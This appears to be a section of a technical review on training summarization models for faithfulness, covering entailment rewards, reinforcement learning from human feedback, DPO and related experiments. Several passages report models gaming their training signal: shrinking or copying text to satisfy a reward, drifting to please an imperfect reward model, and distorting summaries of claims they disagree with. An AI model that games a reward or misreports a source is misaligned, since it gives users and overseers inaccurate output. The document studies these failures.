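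Adding negative samples does not correct errors in the references, which CLIFF still uses as positive samples. If an XSum reference contains an unsupported date, the contrastive loss treats that date as correct and a different unsupported date as wrong. Adams and colleagues nevertheless saw the largest gains on the clinical notes, which have the noisiest references of their three datasets. They suggest combining their approach with loss truncation or cleaner references.

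Experiments with more recent language models show that training with poorly chosen wrong summaries can make a model less faithful. *TrueBrief* reports results for Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, trained on pairs of a good summary and a corrupted copy. For the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), training on the good summaries alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. Corrupting only names and other entities lowered the score to 0.71. Adding a small amount of unsupported material to the corrupted copies raised it to 0.77, but adding a large amount brought it back to 0.71. One explanation in the paper is that heavy corruption changes the style of the text, so the model learns to prefer a style instead of faithful content.

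The benefit also shrank as the models grew. With 1.5 billion parameters, the corrupted summaries raised the score from 0.84 to 0.86. With 3 billion they made no difference, and with 7 billion both kinds of training reached 0.96, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

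## The view that training must judge the model's own summaries

A ranking loss compares summaries that the model wrote before that stage of training began. Supporters of sequence-level training want the model to write new summaries throughout training and have each one scored. They object that the log loss instead measures how well the model predicts the next word when given the start of a summary that a person wrote.

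Faithfulness is a property of whole statements. In "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", neither "mayor" nor "Khan" is an error by itself, but the combination is. Under teacher forcing, the network receives "Former London mayor" as a prefix only if the reference summary contains it, so training on the London article does not test how the network would continue that phrase.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between teacher forcing and actual use, where the model continues its own words. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suggest that it could cause hallucination because a network trained only with correct earlier words may learn to rely on them too much and on the source too little. After one wrong word, it would build on the mistake instead of returning to the source.

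They tested this on translation from German to English, using minimum risk training. The model writes several translations of a sentence, and training lowers their average cost:

risk = Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is the source sentence, y is the reference translation, ŷ is a translation sampled from the model, and P is the probability of ŷ, rescaled so that the probabilities of the sampled translations add up to 1. The loss Δ is 1 minus the BLEU score of ŷ against the reference. Suppose four translations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The risk is 0.68, and training reduces it by moving probability towards the two translations with losses below 0.68. The model continues only its own output during training, so exposure bias does not arise.

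Wang and Sennrich trained models on medical texts with the log loss and then with minimum risk training. They tested the models on texts about computing, law and the Koran, and on film subtitles. German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The table shows the share of hallucinations at different beam sizes. The beam size is the number of partial translations that the search keeps at each step. Label smoothing, a common adjustment to the log loss, discourages extreme confidence.

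| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Log loss, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Log loss with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Log loss with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

In one case, a model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it" after ordinary training and as "We have found it" after minimum risk training.

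Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the models assigned, word by word, to the correct translation and to an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the ordinary model gave both about the same probability. Once such a model has started a hallucination, continuing it carries little penalty in probability, and a wide beam search is more likely to keep a bad start long enough for it to become the top-scoring output. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two sentences' probabilities.

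The experiment supports a link between exposure bias and hallucination, but at least three quarters of the hallucinations remained. Minimum risk training also makes two changes at once, training the model on its own text and scoring whole sentences, and either could have helped. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler way to reduce exposure bias while keeping the log loss. The method replaces a tenth of the reference's earlier words with random ones during training, so that the network also trains on some wrong beginnings.

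The finding applies only partly to summarization. In Wang and Sennrich's study, hallucinations were common only when the text came from an unfamiliar field. On medical texts, which were familiar, the rate was 1% to 2%. The XSum systems that Maynez and colleagues studied hallucinated far more often, even though the test articles were of the same kind as the training articles. Their errors were also usually different, such as a wrong name or date in a summary that was otherwise on topic. Exposure bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of hallucination on XSum, though it could lead to further errors once a false word has appeared.

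Van der Poel and colleagues call the connection to exposure bias "tentative" and point out that the evidence comes from translation. *BRIDO* (2025), a summarization paper focused on hallucination from exposure bias, still cites Wang and Sennrich's translation study for the claim that exposure bias is a major source of hallucination.

### How a sequence-level reward works

A score for a finished summary can measure faithfulness directly, which the log loss cannot do, so the case for scoring whole summaries does not depend on exposure bias. The BLEU score in Wang and Sennrich's experiment did not measure faithfulness either, because it compares a translation with the reference rather than the source.

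No formula connects a small change in the network's parameters to a classifier's verdict on a finished text, because the text consists of separate words that the network either picks or does not. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, describe a standard version called the policy gradient:

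1. The model writes a summary by sampling each word from its own predictions.
2. A program gives the summary a reward, r(sample).
3. The model writes a second summary by taking the most likely word at each step, and the program scores that too. This second reward, r(greedy), serves as a baseline.
4. Training changes the parameters in proportion to [r(sample) − r(greedy)] × ∇ log p(sample).

The term ∇ log p(sample) is the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled summary more probable. Training raises the probability of every word in the sample, given the words before it, if the sample earns more than the baseline, and lowers it if the sample earns less. Suppose the model samples "Fifty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes", which earns 0, while the baseline, its most likely summary, has the right number and earns 1. Training then lowers the probability of all seven words, although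 only the first is wrong. Over many samples, "Leeds" also appears in summaries that earn a high reward, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, but "Fifty" appears only in summaries that earn a low reward, so its probability falls.

The average gradient of the loss with respect to the score of word v is −p_v (r_v − r̄), where r_v is the average reward of the summaries in which the model picks v at some position, and r̄ is the average reward over all the words it could pick there. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with a reward of 1 for a supported summary and 0 for an unsupported one. It assumes that the model makes no other mistakes. As before, a positive gradient means that training lowers the word's score.

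| Word | Probability | Gradient, log loss | Gradient, reward for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty" (the reference's word) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.13 |
| "Fifty" (false) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| "Around" (also true) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Unlike the log loss, the reward raises the probability of "Around". At the last word of the headline, "closes" and "shuts" earn the same reward, so both gradients are zero and training does not shift probability between them. A model that assigns high probability to "shuts" is no longer penalized more than one that makes up a number.

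The method can only reinforce what the model writes. An untrained network would almost never produce a supported sentence, so developers start from a summarizer already trained with the log loss. A single sample also gives a noisy estimate of the average effect, which makes training slow. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, give this as a reason not to sample from the model at all.

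### Rewards that depend on the reference

The first sequence-level rewards for summarization did not measure faithfulness. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) traces sequence-level rewards to work by Ranzato and colleagues in 2015, which used an evaluation score as the reward. Paulus and colleagues applied the approach to summarization in 2017 with ROUGE as the reward, and found that higher ROUGE scores did not mean better summaries.

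Pasunuru and Bansal added a reward based on entailment. Their classifier estimated the probability that the reference summary implied each sentence of the generated summary, and the reward was the average of these probabilities. They used the reference instead of the source document because the document was too long for the classifier and had worked less well when they tried it. They justify this in a footnote by arguing that if the document implies the reference, and the reference implies the generated summary, then the document implies the generated summary.

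A very short sentence is easy to imply, so they multiplied the reward by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. They also kept the log loss in the total loss so that the summaries stayed readable.

On CNN/DailyMail, the average entailment score was 27.2% with the log loss, 28.2% with a ROUGE reward alone and 29.0% with the entailment reward, so more than half of this small gain did not require an entailment reward. Raters also compared See and colleagues' system with a model trained on both the entailment reward and a reward for important words. They preferred the model with both rewards for relevance on 55 articles and See and colleagues' system on 34. The raters' definition of relevance covered correctness, importance and repetition together, so the result does not show whether the summaries became more faithful.

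The transitivity argument fails when the document does not imply the reference. In the London example, a generated summary that includes "2016" would earn a high reward because the reference supports the year, even though the article does not. The reward would also penalize some faithful summaries. If the Leeds article says the factory made shoes, "Leeds shoe factory closes" is faithful, but the reference, "Forty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes", does not imply it. On XSum, where many references are unfaithful, this reward would teach a model to hallucinate much as the log loss does.

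Li and colleagues compared the summary with the source, but the reference still limited the reward. They worked on Gigaword, whose one-sentence sources are short enough for a classifier. One of their source sentences reports that France won the women's team épée by beating China, and an ordinary summarizer wrote "canada wins women 's epee team event". Their reward was:

s = min{e(source, summary), e(source, reference)}

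where e is the entailment score. If the reference scores only 0.3, a summary that scores 0.95 earns 0.3, no more than one that is as poorly supported as the reference. The reward therefore gives no reason to be more faithful than the reference.

Li and colleagues applied this reward to randomly changed versions of the reference, not to summaries generated by the model. They favoured versions that stayed close to the reference and had a high reward, and trained on those with the log loss. They also trained the encoder to recognise entailment as a side task.

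Five postgraduates judged 500 summaries. They found 60.6% of the ordinary model's summaries correct, and 69.4% of those from a model with a gate that filters what the encoder passes on. When Li and colleagues added both entailment methods, the reward and the encoder, to the gated model, the figure rose to 74.2%. The study does not show how much of this gain of 4.8 percentage points came from each method.

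### Rewarding support from the source

Roit, Ferret and colleagues removed the reference summary from the reward altogether in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). Their classifier compares the model's own summary with the full article, which had become practical because entailment classifiers had improved. They used an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 as the classifier, and a summarizer of the same size in most of their experiments.

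#### The reward and the penalty

Roit and colleagues started from a summarizer they had trained on XSum with the log loss, which they call the anchor. The model being trained begins as a copy of the anchor. When it finishes a summary, the classifier estimates the probability e that the article implies the summary, and the model receives a reward of log e at the end-of-summary marker. All earlier tokens get a reward of zero, because the classifier needs a complete sentence.

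On its own, this reward would favour any text that the classifier accepts, including a sentence copied from the article or a statement too vague to be wrong. A second term therefore penalizes the model for moving away from the anchor. The total for a summary y of an article x is:

(1 − α) log e(x, y) + α log [p_anchor(y | x) / p_model(y | x)]

Averaged over the model's summaries, the second term is −α times the KL divergence between the model and the anchor. The weight α sets the balance. Roit and colleagues report one model with α = 0.1 and one with α = 0.2.

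A standard result in reinforcement learning shows what the best possible model would look like under this formula. It would give each summary a probability proportional to

p_anchor(y | x) × e(x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. The ideal model starts from the anchor's probability for each summary and scales it down more when the classifier's score is lower.

The Leeds article gives no number of job losses. Suppose the anchor gives a probability of 0.02 to "Jobs lost as Leeds factory closes" and 0.98 to versions that guess a number, and the classifier gives the first an entailment probability of 0.9 and the guesses 0.3. Because the faithful summary is three times as well supported, its relative weight is multiplied by 3⁴, or 81, when α is 0.2, and by 3⁹, or 19,683, when α is 0.1. Its probability rises from 2% to 62% in the first case and to 99.8% in the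 second. Leaving out the number, which the log loss penalized heavily, is now rewarded, and a small change in α has a large effect.

#### The training loop

In each round of training, the model writes summaries for a batch of 32 articles. The classifier scores the summaries, and the program compares their probabilities under the model and the anchor. The program then updates the model and a second network, the value network, which predicts the total reward from an unfinished summary.

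The value network replaces Pasunuru and Bansal's greedy baseline and helps locate the error. If the expected reward is high at the start of the headline and drops after "Fifty", the program can attribute most of the error to that word, even though the classifier scored only the finished sentence. The network's early predictions are unreliable, so Roit and colleagues trained it alone for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

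No stage uses a reference summary, so a developer could train on articles that nobody has summarized. The references still matter indirectly, because the anchor was trained on them.

#### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues compared the reward with two other uses of the same classifier. In the first, they removed the training pairs whose reference the classifier labeled unsupported and trained on the remaining 60% with the log loss. In the second, they kept all the pairs and tagged each as supported or unsupported, as Filippova did with noise scores. Three people then rated each of 100 summaries from several of the models by answering yes-or-no questions about support, the main idea and conciseness. The table also gives the classifier's output, ROUGE-1 and the average length in tokens.

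| Source of the summary | Supported (people) | Has the main idea | Concise | Supported (classifier) | ROUGE-1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – | – |
| Log loss | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Log loss, filtered references | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
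| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The model with the lighter penalty produced supported summaries about twice as often as the model with ordinary training. The reported margins of error are 5 to 6 points, but they treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. Even with 100 independent ratings per model, the lighter-penalty model's lead over filtering would be too large to attribute to chance. The difference between filtering and ordinary training could be due to chance. Tagging scored 71.6% with the classifier, slightly below filtering, and human raters did not evaluate it.

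This is good evidence for judging the model's own summaries, because all three methods used the same classifier. Filtering may have done badly partly because the classifier is lenient. It accepted 60% of the training references, whereas people found support for only 23.6% of the test references they read, so the filtered data must still have contained many unfaithful summaries. The reward uses the same lenient classifier, but it rises with the classifier's score, so a summary scored 0.95 gets a higher reward than one scored 0.6, although both would pass the filter.

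The two reward models also differ in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is during training. The model with α = 0.1 used a temperature of 1, and the other used 0.3. In further tests, a higher temperature and a smaller α each raised the entailment score and lowered ROUGE, so α alone does not account for the difference between the two rows.

With smaller summarizers, people judged that the source supported 38.3% of summaries from models trained with the reward and 28.3% from models trained with Cao and Wang's CLIFF. The underlying models differed, so this comparison is less direct than the one with filtering.

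On Reddit posts, the classifier classified 94.1% of the summaries from ordinary training as supported. Training with the reward raised this to 99.4%, compared with 94.6% for Stiennon and colleagues' model, which learned from human preferences. However, the same classifier had supplied the reward, and no people rated these summaries for support. On a separate measure that uses questions and answers, ordinary training scored 74.3, training with the reward scored 77.6, and Stiennon and colleagues' model scored 74.2.

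#### How the summaries changed

To find out what the model with α = 0.2 had learned from the reward, Roit and colleagues compared its summaries of the same articles at intervals of 4,000 training steps. They studied 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed from one point to the next, usually from unsupported to supported. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

- In 27 cases, the model dropped a detail. An early summary said that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park. The later one mentioned the arrests but not the suspected offence.
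- In 16 cases, it changed the main claim.
- In 13 cases, it replaced something specific with something broader. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" later "returned to Earth".
- In 8 cases, it replaced a person or another detail with a different one.

Most of the summaries kept the same main event and participants. Dropping details also fits the higher conciseness ratings, since XSum references often contain minor facts that the raters considered unnecessary. The share of the model's words that appear in the article rose from 68.9% with the log loss to 75.0% with α = 0.1, but the copied passages remained short, so the model did not start copying wholesale.

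Trained with the same settings as the larger models, the smallest summarizer, with 220 million parameters, raised its entailment score by cutting its summaries to half the length of the references. Summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can satisfy both the reward and the penalty, and that a larger anchor gives a clearer signal when a summary has become uninformative. In another run, they did obtain a usable small model, whose summaries averaged 17.7 tokens.

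A reward cannot correct errors the classifier misses. By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported, although the classifier had accepted most of them. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article did not mention his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on facts it had learned elsewhere. The uncertain reliability of entailment scores affects most methods for improving faithfulness.

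### Faithfulness rewards for language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied similar rewards to general-purpose language models. In one of the better-controlled comparisons, *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions from a given passage, where a program can check the answer. They tested whether the benefit carried over to summaries.

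The researchers took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write 10,000 passages with questions. Some passages contained deliberately false facts, so that a model could answer correctly only by following the passage instead of its own knowledge. The model being trained wrote a full answer and then a short one. It earned one point if the short answer was right and another for the correct format. It earned a third point if it could still answer the question when given its own full answer in place of the passage.

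Training used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a value network. For comparison, Si and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same 10,000 examples in the ordinary way. They also trained models on XSum itself with SCOPE, a form of preference training. The table shows the share of XSum summaries in which a separate checking model, MiniCheck, found every statement supported.

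| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions | 62.2% | 55.2% |
| Preference training on XSum | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on the questions | 74.4% | 72.4% |

Reinforcement learning made both models more faithful, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made them less so. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 80.7%. The result is striking because the models were trained only on questions, but it does not isolate the effect of replacing the log loss, because fine-tuning used only short answers, whereas reinforcement learning also trained the models to write full sentences. A fairer test would have used the same long answers for both methods.

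Including long answers in training clearly mattered. When Si and colleagues used plain GRPO, with a reward only for short answers, the models learned to copy fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's rating of their longer texts fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, whereas the full method raised it to 79.7. Si and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for the models trained with plain GRPO because the fragments made it meaningless. However, the full method would still give every point to a long answer that correctly named Super Mario's country of origin but added an invented release date.

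*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found a related problem in small models that reason step by step before answering questions about a text. Rewarding only the final answer made unfaithful reasoning more common in responses with correct answers. To address this, the paper also scores individual steps, which gives the model more information about where it went wrong than a single score at the end.

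Other researchers try to keep training from improving one quality at the expense of the rest. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) combines rewards for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency, and adjusts their influence during training. The paper reports that this method produces more balanced summaries than plain GRPO, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it performs about as well as GPT-4.

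It is less clear that the model must write the summaries during training rather than beforehand. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one Llama model with five published methods for reducing false statements. Three of the methods score new responses throughout training, and two learn from responses collected beforehand. The choice of approach made little difference, and on a common set of tests almost none of the results were significantly better than the original model's.

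The rewards mattered more. One method rewarded any true claim, even one irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained such irrelevant claims. Another drove the model towards one-word answers. The study is limited as evidence about summarization because it concerns truth about the world, which is harder to check than support from a given document. Amatya and colleagues also ran one of the methods for only a tenth of its original training.

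Summarizers can also learn from their own text without a reward at every step. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) warn that using a single metric as the reward can make training unstable. They had each model write two similar summaries of an article, scored both with two automatic measures of faithfulness, and kept the pair only if the measures agreed on which was better. Training then raised the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one.

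Ye and colleagues avoided random sampling, which reinforcement learning normally uses, because it produced much less faithful text. On XSum, BART's summaries had an AlignScore of 61.9 with beam search and 19.2 with random sampling. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 86.1 and 67.3. Pairs from beam search and similar methods therefore contain errors closer to those a reader would see. Ye and colleagues report more faithful summaries from BART and three language models, without the collapse in writing ability that training on a reward can cause.

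## The view that people's judgements should be the target

Entailment classifiers and other automatic scores only approximate a careful reader's judgement of a summary, so supporters of preference training collect judgements from readers directly. People compare two summaries of the same text, and the model learns to write the kind they choose.

Stiennon and colleagues argue that maximizing the likelihood of human-written text falls short of producing good summaries for three reasons. The log loss treats a serious error, such as a made-up fact, the same as a trivial one, such as an unexpected synonym. It also rewards the model for giving probability to every reference summary, including the poor ones. Finally, when the model is in use, its own text drifts away from its training text, which can make its output worse.

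A reader's judgement of a finished summary could help with all three problems. A reader can object to "Fifty" and accept "shuts", prefer a model's summary to a bad reference, and judge text that the model wrote.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, some written by the posters and the rest by various models. Before seeing the post, a paid labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The labeler then read the post and recorded which summary was better and how confident they were in that choice. The task is hard even for experts. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

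People could not judge every summary a model writes during training, which came to a million in these experiments. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It starts as a copy of a summarizer trained with the log loss, with an extra output that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a summary y of a post x. Its loss on one comparison is:

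−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimizing this loss is still maximum-likelihood training, but its target is the labelers' choices instead of the words of a reference summary.

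The summarizer then learns by reinforcement learning. It writes a summary, and the total reward is:

r(x, y) − β log [p_model(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

Here p_start is the summarizer after ordinary training. Averaged over the model's summaries, the second term is −β times the model's KL divergence from p_start. This penalty keeps the model from producing only one style of summary and from writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Roit and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty with an entailment classifier.

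The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgements. In a test with an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues varied β and asked labelers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first as the summarizer moved away from its starting point. With further training, labelers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

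The final models used a β of 0.05, which allowed a large change from the starting model. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence reached 14, so the trained model typically assigned its own summary about a million times the probability that the starting model did.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries, which the posters had written themselves, 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only on the references, 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the references, but labelers still preferred them about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

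These results do not show that comparisons teach a model more than good references would. The feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful labeling, whereas the ordinary models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent the same labeling time on writing high-quality summaries, which they say they could not afford.

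They also tested directly whether likelihood is a good stand-in for quality. They checked how often various measures ranked the summary a labeler had picked above the other one, first for pairs written by the smaller ordinary model and then for pairs written by the larger feedback model.

| What picks the better summary | Agreement with a labeler, ordinary model's summaries | Agreement with a labeler, feedback model's summaries |
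|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the 6.7-billion-parameter ordinary model | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 49.9% |
| The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 70.8% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 60.4% |

Log probability only weakly predicted quality among ordinary summaries and did not predict it among better ones. This is probably partly because labelers slightly preferred longer summaries, which usually have a lower total log probability because they contain more words to predict.

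None of these figures separates faithfulness from other qualities, but Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers give summaries separate ratings from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important information, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any detail that wasn't in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The feedback models scored higher than the ordinary ones on all four ratings, including accuracy. But coverage improved the most, and across models it was the one that correlated closely with the overall rating. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier also accepted about the same share of summaries from this kind of model as from one with ordinary training.

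### When accuracy competes with other qualities

A judgement of overall quality rewards faithfulness only as far as the judges notice errors and care about them. The instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Because accuracy came third, a labeler who followed the instructions could reasonably choose a summary with a small invented detail over a faithful one that missed the point of the post.

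Stiennon and colleagues picked an example to illustrate this conflict. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. She fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary says she has doubts about her bridal party and about whether to try on dresses, but she never expresses the second doubt. The other says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

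Training can turn such a narrow majority into a strong tendency. A reward model that matched the four-to-three split exactly would score the inaccurate summary higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. The summarizer that maximizes the total reward gives each summary a probability proportional to

p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β at 0.05, the odds of the inaccurate summary against the accurate one would rise by a factor of (4/3)^20, or about 315. Real training does not reach this ideal, and a reward model does not fit each pair exactly. Still, the formula does not account for the factual error that led nearly half the judges to disagree.

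The reward model can also miss errors that people would catch. Most of the training posts ask for advice. For this test, the researchers instead took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added an invented question, "What should I do?", to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, and the larger one preferred it 74.5% of the time. Both did much better on a cruder error, choosing the correct summary more than 90% of the time over one that swapped the roles of the people involved.

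People do object to unsupported content when it is plain to see. On CNN/DailyMail, labelers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23, though the greater length of the opening sentences explains much of that gap. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 10 of them, the reference contained information that was not in the article, and the labelers had treated that information as made up.

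### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning on a reward model takes a lot of computing. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer this way used about 320 days of graphics-processor time, split across many processors. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the summarizer directly on the pairs and needs neither a reward model nor newly written summaries.

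DPO starts from the formula for the ideal summarizer. Solved for the reward, the formula becomes:

r(x, y) = β log [p_model(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + c(x)

The last term depends on the document but not on the summary. Every summarizer is therefore ideal for some reward, which anyone can read off from how far its probabilities have moved from the starting point. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss cancels c(x) and leaves:

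loss = −log σ( β log [p_model(y_w | x) / p_start(y_w | x)] − β log [p_model(y_l | x) / p_start(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred summary and y_l the rejected one. Suppose y_w is "Forty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes" and y_l is the same headline with "Fifty" in place of "Forty". At the start of training the model has not yet changed, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the first headline and halves that of the second, the loss falls to 0.41.

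The table gives the gradients at the first word of the headline at the start of training, again with β at 0.5.

| Word | Probability | Gradient, log loss | Gradient, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty" (preferred) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| "Fifty" (rejected) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Around" (also true, in neither summary) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Unlike the log loss, DPO does not change the score of "Around". It uses the rejected summary as a negative sample, but its initial push against "Fifty" would be just as strong if the model had given that word a probability of only 0.05.

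A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so the loss can fall while the preferred summary becomes less probable, provided the rejected summary's probability falls by a larger factor.

The DPO loss has no term that checks a summary against the facts in the document. If the preferred headline ended in "closes" and the rejected one in "shuts", which mean the same thing, DPO would widen the gap between their probabilities as strongly as it would for "Forty" and "Fifty". Whether DPO teaches faithfulness depends on how the preferred summaries differ from the rejected ones.

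### Pairs built around faithfulness

Two studies from 2026 use pairs of summaries that are meant to differ in faithfulness. Software makes or finds the errors, and the summary with fewer errors becomes the preferred one, without people choosing between them.

*TrueBrief* adds errors to a copy of a good summary. A program finds the names and other entities in the summary, and a language model replaces them with false ones. The system then rewrites at least one sentence to include unsupported information. It keeps the style close to the original so that the model being trained cannot distinguish the two by style alone. To measure the results, GPT-4o splits each new summary into separate statements and checks what share of them the source supports.

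The smallest model scored 0.77 with DPO and 0.73 with ordinary fine-tuning, but this advantage disappeared as the models grew. DPO also made the smallest model's summaries slightly more complete, so its higher score did not come from saying less. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o rated the DPO summaries a little less complete and less relevant than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding more wrong examples did not help either, as the smallest model scored between 0.73 and 0.74 when trained with three spoiled copies of each good summary.

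Seethakantha and colleagues used their model's own errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarized notes on hospital stays, and a detector looked for medical content that the notes did not support. The model then revised its summary to remove the flagged content, and the cycle repeated until it reached a fixed limit or the detector found nothing more. The first draft served as the rejected summary and the revision as the preferred one.

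One of the two detectors tested was MedCat, a program that links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard lists of concepts. The other was a language model with instructions based on MedAlign, a set of clinicians' guidelines. Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which system had written it.

| Method | Unsupported content | Contradictions of the notes | Total |
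|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision guided by MedCat, no training | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision guided by MedAlign, no training | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| DPO on pairs from MedCat revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

DPO cut the total by 48% compared with prompting, and the trained model needs no detector to generate summaries. The clinicians' relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the improvement did not come from making the summaries empty.

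All of the reduction was in unsupported content. The number of contradictions stayed at eight, although revision with the same detector had left only one, and the study does not explain why training did not produce a similar drop. The counts are small, so chance may have played a part. In two smaller models, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 and from 15 to 13, by a single clinician's count.

The striking contrast with ordinary fine-tuning does not show that the log loss is the cause, because the training data also differed. Fine-tuning used summaries by clinicians, who may know things that are not in the notes, while DPO used the model's own corrected drafts. Seethakantha and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the corrected drafts alone. *TrueBrief* made the equivalent comparison, using the same good summaries for both methods, and found a much smaller benefit.

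### When preferences work against the source

Developers of general-purpose models use preference training for more than summarization, such as making answers more helpful and discouraging harmful ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* investigates how this training affects a model that has to report a claim it has learned to reject.

#### The paired documents

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template of about 264 words that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, and only the claim differs. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. A model will normally agree with the first claim and disagree with the second, but a faithful summary has to report either one as written.

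The pairs fall into three groups: 386 cover health misinformation, false science and social prejudice; 248 cover plain facts and mathematics; and 306 cover contested political, moral and scientific questions, on which a model should have no firm view.

Each model summarized every document in one sentence. Another language model judged whether the summary reported the claim at full strength. A summary could add a clearly separate note that the claim was wrong and still count as faithful. On a sample of 100 outputs, this judge's verdicts on faithfulness always matched those of the majority of five human annotators.

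The main measure is the faithfulness gap, the share of summaries that are faithful when the model agrees with the claim minus the share that are faithful when it disagrees. A model that only reported its sources would have a gap of zero. All 22 models and training stages in the study had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

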